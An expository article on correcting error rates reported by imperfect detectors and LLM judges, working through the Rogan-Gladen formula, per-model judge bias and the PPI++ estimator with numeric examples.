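A detector with a recall of 0.25 and a false positive rate of 0.11, roughly the values for hedges in short factual answers, flags 12.4% of answers from a model that is wrong 10% of the time. If the model is wrong 40% of the time, the detector flags 100 of the 400 false answers in a set of 1,000 and 66 of the 600 true ones, or 16.6% in total. The score rises by only 4.2 percentage points when the error rate quadruples.

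Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reported rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × true rate

and so

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the detector's error rates from a hand-labelled set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires recall to exceed the false positive rate. If the two were equal, the detector would report the same rate for every model, and the formula would divide by zero.

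For the hedge counter, the divisor is 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14. The formula recovers true rates of 10% and 40% from reported rates of 12.4% and 16.6%, but a change of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the estimate by 1 ÷ 0.14, or about seven points. With 1,000 answers, the reported 16.6% has a sampling margin of about 2.3 points either way, so the corrected estimate could be from 24% to 56%. Uncertainty in the detector's error rates widens this range. If the false positive rate were 0.12, a reported 12.4% would correspond to a true rate of 3% instead of 10%.

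A good detector avoids most of this problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two reviewers had made similar points. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the divisor is 0.84 and a one-point change moves the estimate by only 1.2 points.

When errors are rare, false alarms dominate the reported rate, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains. If a model were wrong only 1% of the time, the hedge counter would report 11.1%, and nearly all of its flags would be false alarms. A detector that rarely flags anything has the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a system that handles transactions, and argues that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge gives no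 information about the true rate. That claim is slightly too strong, because if a judge were known to catch 20% of individual failures, finding none in 1,000 exchanges would make a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. But the paper's recall figure can't support that calculation, because it counts kinds of failure rather than individual ones.

### When the detector's error rates change

Suppose the model that is wrong 40% of the time starts to hedge half as often, on true and false answers alike. Recall falls to 0.125 and the false positive rate to 0.055. In 1,000 answers, the detector now flags 50 false ones and 33 true ones, so the reported rate falls from 16.6% to 8.3%, although the model makes as many errors as before. Correcting the new score with the old recall and false positive rate gives an error rate of −19%, which is impossible.

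A smaller change is more dangerous because the result looks plausible. If the model hedged a quarter less, the detector would report about 12.4%, and the correction would estimate the true rate at about 10%, a quarter of its actual value.

The correction fails because it treats recall and the false positive rate as fixed properties of the detector. For a hedge counter, recall is how often a particular model hedges when it is wrong, and the false positive rate is how often it hedges when it is right. Both can change with a new model or prompt.

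LLM judges can also misrank models when they grade one less accurately than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5 7B on difficult multiple-choice questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma. The correction's divisor, which is smaller when the judge is less accurate, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the confidence interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points worse to 53 points better, which is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

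Fiedler recommends estimating the divisor for each model and reporting the difference between the divisors with a confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning, but the correction can still be poor when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still made Gemma look 8.9 points less accurate when the two models were almost equal.

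A more robust method, PPI++, starts from hand labels for the model in question and uses the detector only to refine them:

estimate = error rate in the labelled sample + λ × (reported rate for all answers − reported rate in the labelled sample)

The weight λ shrinks as the detector gets worse, so a poor detector does little harm. PPI++ gave the right direction in biology, but its estimate of Gemma's lead, 14.9 points, was too high. It needs new hand labels for every new model, and a weak detector only slightly reduces the number needed. For the model that is wrong 40% of the time, the best weight for the hedge counter is about 0.24. Even with unlimited unlabelled answers, the counter would reduce the number of hand labels needed for a given precision by only about 3%. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4, with a recall of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.15 under the factuality rule, would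 reduce it by about half.
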